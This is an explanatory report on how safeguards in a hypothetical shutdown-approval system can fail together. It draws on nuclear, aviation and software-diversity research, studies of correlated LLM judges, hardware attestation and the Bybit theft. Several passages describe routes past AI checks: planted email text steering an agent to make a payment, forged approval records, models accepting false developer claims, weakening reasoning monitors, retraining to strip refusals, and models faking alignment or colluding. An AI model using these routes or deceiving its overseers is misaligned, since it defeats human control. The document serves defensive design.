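Ma and colleagues distinguish two ways a digital system can cause joint failure. Its redundant channels may fail together, as two copies of a program might, or the failure of one digital system may disable many pumps and valves that depend on it, perhaps in several safety systems. They point out that the NRC's diversity requirements are aimed mainly at the second, and that risk models should represent these dependencies explicitly instead of using a general parameter to cover them.

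The NRC first set out its policy on digital common-cause failure in 1993. The commissioners broadened it in May 2023, and the staff issued matching review guidance (Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9) in 2024. Under the 2023 policy, an applicant must assess the whole facility for vulnerability to digital common-cause failures. It must analyze each failure it can postulate and show either that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure or that the failure would add little risk.

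One way to do this is to provide a diverse backup, which may perform the same function or a different one. The applicant has to document why the backup is unlikely to suffer the same common-cause failure. The 1993 policy made such a backup the standard response whenever a postulated failure could disable a safety function. The 2023 version also accepts other measures if the applicant can justify them, and greater risks require stronger justification. If those measures prove inadequate and the risk is significant, the applicant must provide the diverse backup.

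The policy also calls for displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of and different from the digital system, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand. An applicant may propose another approach if the plant would be equally safe.

The policy therefore has no fixed list of differences that make a backup diverse enough. A 1994 NRC guide, NUREG/CR-6303, helps engineers judge diversity by dividing it into six kinds: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. It ranks the options within each kind. For equipment, two fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers rank highest, and the same design from two manufacturers ranks well below that. For people, separate companies rank highest, followed by separate management teams within one company, then separate programmers. Under this ranking, an agency that assigned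 its gate and its model to two teams under the same director would have a weaker form of diversity than if it had used separate companies.

Even a diverse backup may share its inputs with the main system. A 1984 NRC rule required pressurized-water reactors to have backup equipment in case the normal shutdown system failed. The equipment had to be diverse from that system only from the sensor output onward, so both could read the same sensors. The agency's gate and module would have the same weakness if they shared a roster of officials.

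### Aviation's three analyses

US rules for large airliners set two conditions for any catastrophic failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people. It must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours or less, and it must not result from any single failure. A manufacturer can't satisfy the second condition by arguing that the single failure is very rare. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote this condition explicitly into its system safety rule in 2024, after applying it for many years through guidance and other rules.

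Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers use the product rule to estimate such low failure rates. The rule holds only if failures are independent, so manufacturers carry out a three-part common-cause analysis, which the engineering body SAE International describes in its standard ARP4761A.

In **zonal analysis**, engineers look for problems caused by physical proximity. They divide the aircraft into zones and examine everything installed in each one, whichever system it belongs to. They might find a hydraulic pipe that could leak onto another system's wiring, or a place where a mechanic working on one unit could easily damage its neighbor. Diagrams of the individual systems would not show these problems.

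**Particular risks analysis** starts from events outside the systems under study, such as a fire, a bird strike, a burst tire, lightning or fragments from an engine. For each event, engineers work out everything it could affect, then check whether the aircraft could still fly and land.

**Common-mode analysis** tests the assumption that failures are independent. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident. Where the tree shows that an accident requires two components to fail, they ask whether a shared design error, software fault, manufacturing defect or maintenance mistake could cause both failures. An agency could apply the same analysis to the claim that an attacker must defeat the gate, the module and the model.

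#### United Airlines Flight 232

On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems, and the pilots could fly it with any one of them. Fragments of the engine's fan disk cut the lines of two systems in the tail, and the breakup of the engine destroyed parts of the third. The pilots lost all normal control and steered by varying the thrust of the two wing engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

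The three hydraulic systems had separate fluid and pumps, and none was faulty before the engine failed. All three had lines near the tail engine because they had to reach the control surfaces there. After the accident, McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, added a valve that would preserve fluid in one system if its lines in the tail broke. The systems still shared that location, but the same damage would no longer drain all three.

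The original cause was a tiny defect in the metal of the fan disk, from which a crack had grown. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that United's inspectors had missed the crack and that the airline's inspection process had not allowed enough for human error. A weakness in maintenance and physical proximity had together disabled equipment that the inspectors had never touched.

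#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down if the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure this angle, but on any given flight MCAS used only one of them. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

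A rule against catastrophic single failures did not prevent this because Boeing had not classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic. It had assumed that the pilots would recognize and counter the problem within seconds, so it counted them as a second safeguard. But the false reading that activated MCAS also set off a stall warning and other confusing alerts, which made it harder for the pilots to respond correctly.

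Much of the checking had also taken place inside Boeing. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, and it delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The panel also heard reports of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work.

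The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of aircraft on its behalf, and air travel became much safer during that time. Manufacturers' engineers often know a system better than anyone at the regulator does. But the designer and the reviewer can share an employer, along with its deadlines and mistaken assumptions. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay inactive if they disagreed, so it no longer depended on one sensor. To address the shared employer, Congress passed a law in 2020 giving the FAA more control over the employees who certify for it.

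### What carries over to an approval system

The agency could adopt the search for coupling factors almost unchanged. Its engineers could ask who designed each layer, who maintains it, what information it relies on and where it runs, then look for answers that the layers share. A zonal analysis might show that the gate and the module's management software run under the same administrator account. In a particular risks analysis, engineers could start with an event such as the theft of that account's password and trace everything it would affect. These methods don't require failure rates, but they do require people who understand all three layers and have permission to inspect them.

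The agency could also adopt a version of aviation's single-failure rule, under which no single fault, theft or order would be enough to carry out a shutdown without the required approvals. The 737 MAX suggests that someone outside the agency should review which failures it counts as catastrophic and who it counts as a second safeguard. Otherwise, the agency could satisfy the rule on paper with an assumption that nobody else has checked.

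The nuclear failure rates do not carry over, because the agency has no comparable pool of records. Even with 15 years of data from roughly a hundred reactors, the estimates for diesel generators depend on a handful of shared-cause events. The agency should also be wary of very small calculated probabilities. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety has cautioned that figures much lower than one severe core-damage accident per 100,000 years of plant operation would be difficult to validate.

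The rates also describe accidents, whereas an attacker can look for the weakest route. A saboteur with drawings of the Fukushima plant could have gone straight to the switchgear. By the estimates for a pair of generators, nearly 99% of failures to keep running leave one generator working, but a saboteur trying to black out the plant would concentrate on causing the failures that stop both. The chance of joint failure then depends on what the attacker knows and can reach, information that isn't in old maintenance records. Gregoire notes that nuclear safety has extensive guidance on independent levels of defense and that nuclear security has no equivalent.

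The nuclear classification also barely covers people who mean to cause harm. The human causes Ma and colleagues list are accidental actions, inadequate maintenance, inadequate procedures and failures to follow the correct procedure. The list has no separate category for a manager who deliberately orders staff to disable every safeguard at once.

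## Separately built safeguards that miss the same cases

Two safeguards can fail together even when they share no parts, supplier or maintenance crew. Some cases are harder to judge than others, and people who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same hard ones. An engineer who lists every shared component could still miss this risk, because it comes from the difficulty of the cases.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

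N-version programming is a way of making software more reliable. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer most of them give. By the mid-1980s, Airbus had put two separately written programs in the flap controls of its A310 airliner, and Swedish State Railways had done the same for signals around Gothenburg. Engineers who calculated the benefit assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

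In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

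Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. At their individual failure rates, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They actually failed together on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up bad habits from the same teachers. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by computing the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when that point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the second case. The mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another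 on 37, all of which the first also failed. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

The experiment covered a single small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile, although less reliable than the independence assumption implies. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment could detect dependence because the programs failed often enough for their shared failures to be counted. Butler and Finelli argue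 in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

### Why the same inputs defeat different builders

Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that predicts this pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts it to AI systems that write, defend and test software. The model gives each input a difficulty, the chance that a randomly chosen builder's version fails on it. The versions fail independently of each other on any one input, but across a mixture of easy and hard inputs, their failures coincide more often than the product of their individual failure rates predicts.

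Suppose the hypothetical agency commissions two approval checkers from separate teams, and improper orders come in two equally common kinds. One kind lacks a second approval, and any team's checker wrongly passes 1% of these orders. The other kind has a second approval from a deputy whose authority expired that morning, and any team's checker wrongly passes 19% of them. Each checker therefore wrongly passes 10% of all improper orders, and the product rule gives a 1% chance that both pass the same improper order.

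On orders with a missing approval, both checkers fail 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). On orders with an expired approval, both fail 3.61% of the time (0.19 × 0.19). The average is 1.81%, nearly twice the prediction. Expired approvals account for 95% of each checker's failures, so if one checker has failed, the order probably has an expired approval and the other checker is more likely to fail too. The beta-factor model also gives 1.81% for two layers with these failure rates and β = 0.1, but it assumes a shared cause that engineers could look for and remove, which this example doesn't have.

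The general formula is

P = E[a(x)] × E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x))

where P is the chance that both safeguards fail, a(x) and b(x) are their chances of failing on input x, and E is the average over all inputs. The first part is the product rule. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the inputs that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.0081. When both versions come from the same pool of builders, the covariance can't be negative, so independence is the best result the agency could hope for.

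Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to builders who deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for the other, so the covariance can be negative. Suppose the second checker uses a method that passes 19% of orders with a missing approval but only 1% of those with an expired one. It still fails on 10% of improper orders overall, but both checkers now fail on only 0.19% of each kind, about a fifth of what the product rule gives.

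This is the best theoretical argument for combining software, hardware and training. It applies better to the gate and the model than to the gate and the hardware module, because the gate and the module check the same signatures. Somebody would still have to test the safeguards on the same cases and compare their mistakes.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which are systems such as Claude Code that let a language model write and run programs. The 23 underlying models and three programming languages made 69 combinations, 48 of which produced a program that passed 200 tests. They then ran those programs on a million random cases.

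Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Using a different programming language made little difference. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same tests. Among similar pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests in 55% of pairs written by different agents and 65% of pairs written by the same agent.

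The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which two parts of the task require. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. This isn't always the smallest circle that contains them, and it can be enormous when the points are almost in a line. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. A clearer specification could prevent such failures, but the circle mistake came from misunderstanding the geometry.

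Combining the programs still greatly reduced failures. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell by two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures, a more than thousandfold reduction.

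The agency's stack is stricter than a majority vote because any one layer can block the order. If two of the three layers make the same mistake, the third can still prevent the shutdown, whereas in a vote the other two would override it. If all three make the same mistake, the stack does no better than a vote.

Ghanem describes a second 2026 study, in which Nogueira and colleagues tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The result depended much more on which models were combined than on the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

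These findings matter to the agency if coding agents write the software for both its gate and its hardware module. Ghanem warns that two contractors can have separate staff, managers and budgets and still share blind spots because they license the same AI model. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence directly, by comparing how often a checker misses flaws in the builder's own work with how often it misses flaws from other sources. If it misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the builder and checker have related weaknesses. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems that write, defend and test the same software all fail together, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

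A human reviewer probably misses different cases from a model, but can easily come to miss the same ones. Ghanem argues that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. The agency could reduce this problem by having its officials record a decision before seeing the model's assessment.

### A rule layer and four model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards more like the agency's. The tested safeguards decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. Yang used 1,119 prelabeled actions, 560 of which the safeguards should have blocked.

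One safeguard was a rule layer, which compares the text of an action with 174 patterns and uses no AI model. The other four were model judges, which are general-purpose chat models (one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic) that read the action and give a verdict. All five could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human reviewer. The table shows how often two of the pairs missed an action they should have blocked, counting a referral as a catch.

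| Pair | Miss rate of each alone | Joint rate predicted by the product rule | Joint rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each of the two judges missed 59 of the 560 actions. They had 29 misses in common, so when one judge missed an action, the other also missed it 49% of the time. The rule layer missed only seven (12%) of the 59 actions that one of the judges missed, which is close to its ordinary miss rate.

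#### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of cases that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, g is 59/560, or 0.105, and P is 29/560, or 0.052. The result is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. The rule layer and the judge score 2.06, slightly above 2 because they missed slightly fewer actions together than the product rule predicts.

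The score is easy to misread when the layers differ in quality. Suppose one layer misses 5% of cases and another misses 50%, including every case the first one misses. The second layer adds no protection, but the formula still gives 1.62. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score for each stack next to the actual one. For the pairs in the table, the lowest possible score is between 1.00 and 1.06, so unequal layer quality does not explain the difference between the pairs' actual scores.

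The next table covers larger stacks. It uses a stricter count, in which a referral to a human is a miss.

| Stack | Actions that every layer missed, out of 560 | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic judges | 35 | 1.32 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one Anthropic judge | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

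Four judges together protect less than two independent layers would. The last figure is based on only two actions, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.8.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other four judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, while pairs of Anthropic judges scored between 1.22 and 1.32. The NRC's guide to diversity ranks separate companies as the best way to get independent people, but the same cases can be hard for models from different companies. Yang could not establish how much of the judges' overlap was due to hard cases, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted referrals.

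#### What an extra layer adds

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value in a stack. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the group missed and an extra safeguard would catch. Under the stricter count, the rule layer caught 86 across the four groups, and a fourth judge caught 22. Adding rules for cloud services then reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that the judges had missed, because every group of three had already stopped those actions. An agency that looked only at the rule layer's own miss rate could have wrongly concluded that the new rules made the stack safer.

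The results also depend on whether referrals count as catches. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. If referrals count, it missed 1.4% of the actions and was by far the most accurate judge. If they don't, it missed 9.8%, about the same as the others. The agency should count a referral as a catch only if a person will actually review the order before the system carries it out.

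Yang also recorded which model answered each request. For one judge, the provider substituted a different version in 50 of 112 batches, usually with no other sign of the change. An agency that rents its model would need similar records to know whether it is still using the version it tested.

#### How far the results carry over

The rule layer had an advantage on most of these actions because its developers had tuned it on one of the three collections and patched gaps that a second one exposed. It missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those two, but 52.9% in the third, which covered cloud services and other areas outside its rules. At that rate, a layer lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if their misses are fully independent.

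Every safeguard missed most of the dangerous commands collected by another research team. Pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge were only about midway between independence and complete dependence, though still more independent than pairs of judges.

Yang did not show that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Yang set a standard for declaring independence before collecting most of the judges' verdicts, and the data did not meet it, largely because there were too few cases that both missed. The results are compatible with either independence or moderate dependence.

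Nobody in the study changed their actions to get past the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that even correlations measured under attack do not predict what an attacker achieves against the combined layers. Yang likewise warns against treating a score near 2 as protection from someone who looks for cases that both layers miss.

The study also had no hardware layer, and none of its safeguards checked signatures or approvals. The agency's gate follows fixed rules, like the rule layer, and its trained model interprets text, like a judge. It is therefore reasonable to expect the gate and the model to make mostly different mistakes in ordinary use, but the study gives no reason to expect this of the gate and the hardware module.

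### Weaknesses that training methods share

The agency might try to strengthen the trained layer by using several training methods on the same model. Dung and Mai's ratings, which rest on argument alone, suggest the methods in common use would add little to each other. The table shows their ratings for five of the seven techniques they rated. "May fail" means they see a real chance of failure under that condition.

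| Condition | Training on human ratings | Training on AI ratings | Training under a weaker supervisor | Debate before a human judge | Editing internal concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay much for safety | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model learns early to fake good behavior | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
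| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Lessons from training carry over in dangerous ways | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The columns for AI ratings and a weaker supervisor are identical, and the column for human ratings differs from them only on collusion. The other two techniques depart further from standard training. In one, a human divides each task into parts for weaker AI systems. The other is to build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai think both would avoid many of these weaknesses, but would be very expensive or perform much worse.

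Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to the last condition in the table, where a model may behave well on its training examples but differently in situations unlike them. An order to cut off a province's phones during a power struggle would probably differ from most of the training examples for the agency's model.

Recent evidence on how well alignment training carries over to new situations is mixed. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has an interest in its training working well, which makes the admission more credible.

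Four months earlier, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But public tests already existed for all ten failures, so the agents could measure their progress. There appears to be no comparable public test of whether a model will refuse a superior's order because an approval is missing. The agency would have to write one, and could not be sure its test cases resembled a real crisis.

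The agency could add a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to ignore the approval rule. Lindsey reports growing concern at Anthropic that such monitors will catch less as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Even a monitor built by another company therefore depends on how much of its reasoning the model writes out.

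### Errors that a proof can't remove

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. A proof does not depend on a language model's judgment, so Ghanem regards it as independent of the model for the properties it covers. The agency's engineers could prove, for instance, that the gate never releases a shutdown order without valid signatures from two different people on the roster. Such a proof would rule out a coding error that let one official's signature count twice.

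Such a proof still rests on assumptions about the hardware and software underneath. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that its developers proved correct. The proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, all work as intended.

The proof also can't show that the approval rule is a good one. Suppose the rule lets a deputy sign for an absent official and lets the director appoint the deputies. The director could send the chief lawyer on leave, appoint a loyal aide as deputy, and have the aide provide the second signature. The gate would release the order, and the proof would still hold. If the engineers built the hardware module and trained the model to follow the same rule, those layers would accept the order too, even if they implemented the rule perfectly.

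Some software engineers have tried to catch such errors by writing the specification more than once. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers produced two independent specifications and checked mathematically that they agreed before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote three specifications, each in a different specification language. Knight and Leveson considered those independent only in syntax, since a single author would probably carry the same misunderstanding into all three.

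The agency could similarly ask two groups of lawyers to write the approval rule separately, then compare the drafts. One group might forbid the director to appoint the chief lawyer's deputy, and the difference would reveal the problem. But the comparison would not reveal a case that both groups had overlooked. For example, if two people each claimed to be the lawful director and neither draft covered this, the gate, the module and the model would all have to act on a roster that might name the wrong person.

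## How the hardware, software and trained layers depend on one another

A common cause makes several layers fail at once, as when the altered roster gets an improper order past the gate, the module and the model. A dependency exists when one layer works only if another does. For example, the agency's model can refuse an order with a missing approval only if the serving software shows it the true record of approvals, so an intruder who takes over that software also defeats the model. The reverse is not true, because fooling the model does not weaken the gate's signature checks.

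Suppose the gate wrongly passes ten of every 1,000 improper orders, six because of bugs in its code and four because an intruder controls the serving system. When the model sees a true record, it wrongly accepts 10% of improper orders. Under the product rule, one order in 1,000 would get past both. But the intruder can show the model a false record that it accepts, so all four of those orders get through, plus an average of 0.6 of the other six, for a total of 4.6. Training the model until it fails only 1% of the time would lower the total to just 4.06, because better training helps only when the record is true.

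### What the hardware can confirm

The security chips on the agency's servers keep unapproved software from starting. They identify a program by its measurement, a short digital fingerprint of its exact code. A chip can also sign a report of the measurement so that someone elsewhere can compare the measurement with the expected value, a process called remote attestation.

The comparison shows which program is running, but not whether that program does what it should. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes running the servers that relay requests to AI models inside secure hardware, notes that attestation proves the identity of code, "not benignity". If a programmer leaves out the gate's test for a second signer and the agency adds that version to its approved list, the chips will start it and report a match. A match is reassuring only if someone has audited the source code and others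 can rebuild the program from it and get the same fingerprint.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested such checks on a software imitation of a security chip. The measurements included a stand-in for the AI model's fingerprint. The checker accepted a fresh report from an unaltered system and flagged one in which the model's fingerprint had changed. It also rejected an old report presented as new and a forged record of the AI's action attached to a genuine report. But Sokolov points out that even a perfect result "says nothing about whether an action was authorised". Some operators leave the model out of the measurement. If the agency did that, its chips would still report a match after someone swapped the model for one that never refuses.

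Hardware can prove that a safety filter ran, but the filter may still be poor. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives users signed proof that a particular filter checked an AI agent's reply. It detected all ten simulated attempts to cheat by altering the filter code and all 200 by altering reports or replies. Yet one of the filters they used caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a user could hold valid proof and still receive something harmful. The measurement also didn't cover the agent, which the developer loads later, and a flaw in the measured program could let the agent bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

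The agency's sealed module provides stronger protection than the server chips because it checks the officials' approvals itself, but it still depends on an accurate roster and on officials who know what they are approving.

### What the software controls

The serving software determines which model runs and what text the model receives. It also labels the text by source, and models rely on those labels. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. If the agency's software labeled a stranger's text as an instruction from the director, the model would give it the director's authority.

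The labels can be wrong even without an intruder. When a conversation with an AI agent grows too long, the software has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The software inserted every summary as though the user had written it.

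Fei and colleagues then studied a checker that uses the user's messages to decide which actions an agent may take. In one test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and an attacker had planted a notice giving a different one. The checker allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases in one version and 59% in another when it worked from a summary, but in none when it worked from the user's own words.

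The gate can also depend on the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI system whose user asks it to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains planted text requesting a payment. The system passes the payment request to a second AI that handles finance, without mentioning that the user allowed it only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm which system called it, but it cannot detect that text in an email prompted the call.

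The agency's rule covers shutdowns but not routine work, so the gate has to distinguish between them. If it relies on the model's description of each command, a misled model could describe a shutdown as maintenance, and the gate would not require approvals. In the agency's design, the phone network would still reject the order because it lacks the module's signature. But the gate would have added no protection, so engineers should make it classify commands from the exact instructions going to the network.

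### Approvals that the model sees only as text

A model that reads a list of approvals can't tell who wrote the list. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any checker with nothing but text to go on:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

Here p_L is the chance that the checker accepts a genuine record, and p_A is the chance that it accepts a forged one. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of record apart by reading them. It ranges from 0, if they are indistinguishable, to 1, if a reader could always tell which is which.

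Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between the agency's genuine and forged approval records is 0.05. If the model accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 90% of forged ones. If a forger exactly matches the format and typical contents of genuine records, and nothing else in the text reveals the forgery, TV is zero and the model accepts both kinds equally often. Further training can't change this, because a better-trained model still has only the text to judge by.

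Fei and colleagues address this by authenticating each of the user's messages when it arrives and passing it to the checker word for word. The agent itself still read the summary, but none of the attacker's actions went through in 40 test runs under attack. An attacker could still make the checker refuse everything.

The agency could similarly give its model a tool that verifies signatures. But the serving software would run the tool and pass the answer to the model as more text, so an intruder who controlled that software could supply a false answer. The tool would help the model catch forged paperwork from outsiders, but the model would still depend on the serving software.

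Without such a tool, a model may accept weak evidence of identity. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped develop them. All five rejected the unsupported claim. The researchers then asked each model to write a test that would identify a real developer. Claude refused. ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers could show only knowledge. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, even though the answers drew on public information and general engineering knowledge.

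The study was small, and Abbas and Xu did not observe any model using tools on the false developer's behalf. Qwen and Mistral also said the verdict gave the user no extra access. But an official with only one signature might tell the agency's model that the second approval came by telephone, and offer convincing details. The model would have no better way to check that story than the three models in the study had.

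### Coupling factors in the agency's stack

The table applies the nuclear engineers' search for coupling factors to the agency's hypothetical design and shows which layers each factor affects. It assumes that one AI company supplies both the model and the serving software, another company makes the chips, and updates to all three layers go through one system.

| Coupling factor | Software gate | Hardware layer | Trained disposition |
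|---|---|---|---|
| Written approval rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier | Yes | Only if the AI company also configures it | Yes |
| Signing keys | Yes | Yes | Through the record it reads |
| Update channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Administrators | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Information about the command | Through the signers | Through the signers | Yes |

The written approval rule applies to every layer, so any loophole in it, such as the director's power to appoint the chief lawyer's deputy, affects every layer.

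A mistake or a dishonest employee at the AI company could affect both the gate and the model. Because a separate company makes the chip, the same problem is less likely to reach the hardware, unless the AI company also sets up the module or decides which fingerprints to approve. But the agency must then trust the chip maker too. As Sokolov notes, attestation moves trust to the hardware vendor and whoever manages the keys. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, that was Amazon, whose cloud service ran the computers and vouched for the measurements.

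Someone who steals two officials' signing keys can produce approvals that both the gate and the module accept. The model doesn't check keys, and the record it reads shows two approvals, so nothing in the record would prompt it to refuse.

Whoever controls the update channel can replace the gate's code, the module's internal software and the model. Someone who can retrain a model can also remove its refusals, which is the stated aim of *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). The hardware entry would change to "no" if the module accepted only updates signed by a separate body.

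Administrators can change the gate's settings and load a different model. They have less power over the hardware because the sealed module doesn't release its keys to them, but they may be able to edit the roster or approve a new fingerprint. Physical access also weakens some hardware protections. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes this weakness in the secure processing areas used for AI. Administrators also take orders, so the agency's head may be able to change all three layers lawfully.

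The last row is different because false information can deceive the officials whose signatures the gate and the module check, so neither layer has to be broken.

### False information as a shared cause

An approval device signs the digital fingerprint of a command. Officials cannot read the fingerprint, so they rely on a screen to see which command it stands for. If the screen shows a routine test but the device signs a shutdown, the signatures will be genuine and will pass every signature check.

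A similar deception caused a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) reports a loss of about $1.5 billion. Bybit kept the stolen funds in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transfer. The signers had separate devices, but they all prepared and reviewed transfers through Safe{Wallet}, a web interface run by another company.

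The attackers gained access through a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the interface. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports the interim findings of Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft. Sygnia found the same altered code on every computer that Bybit's staff had used to start and sign the transfer, but no sign of an intrusion into Bybit's own systems. Bybit (2025) said the attackers had deceived its signers into approving a malicious transaction.

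The signature checks worked as intended. According to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), outside investigators found no vulnerability in the wallet's contracts, the programs that enforce the signature rule. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the signers approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet, thinking it was a routine transfer.

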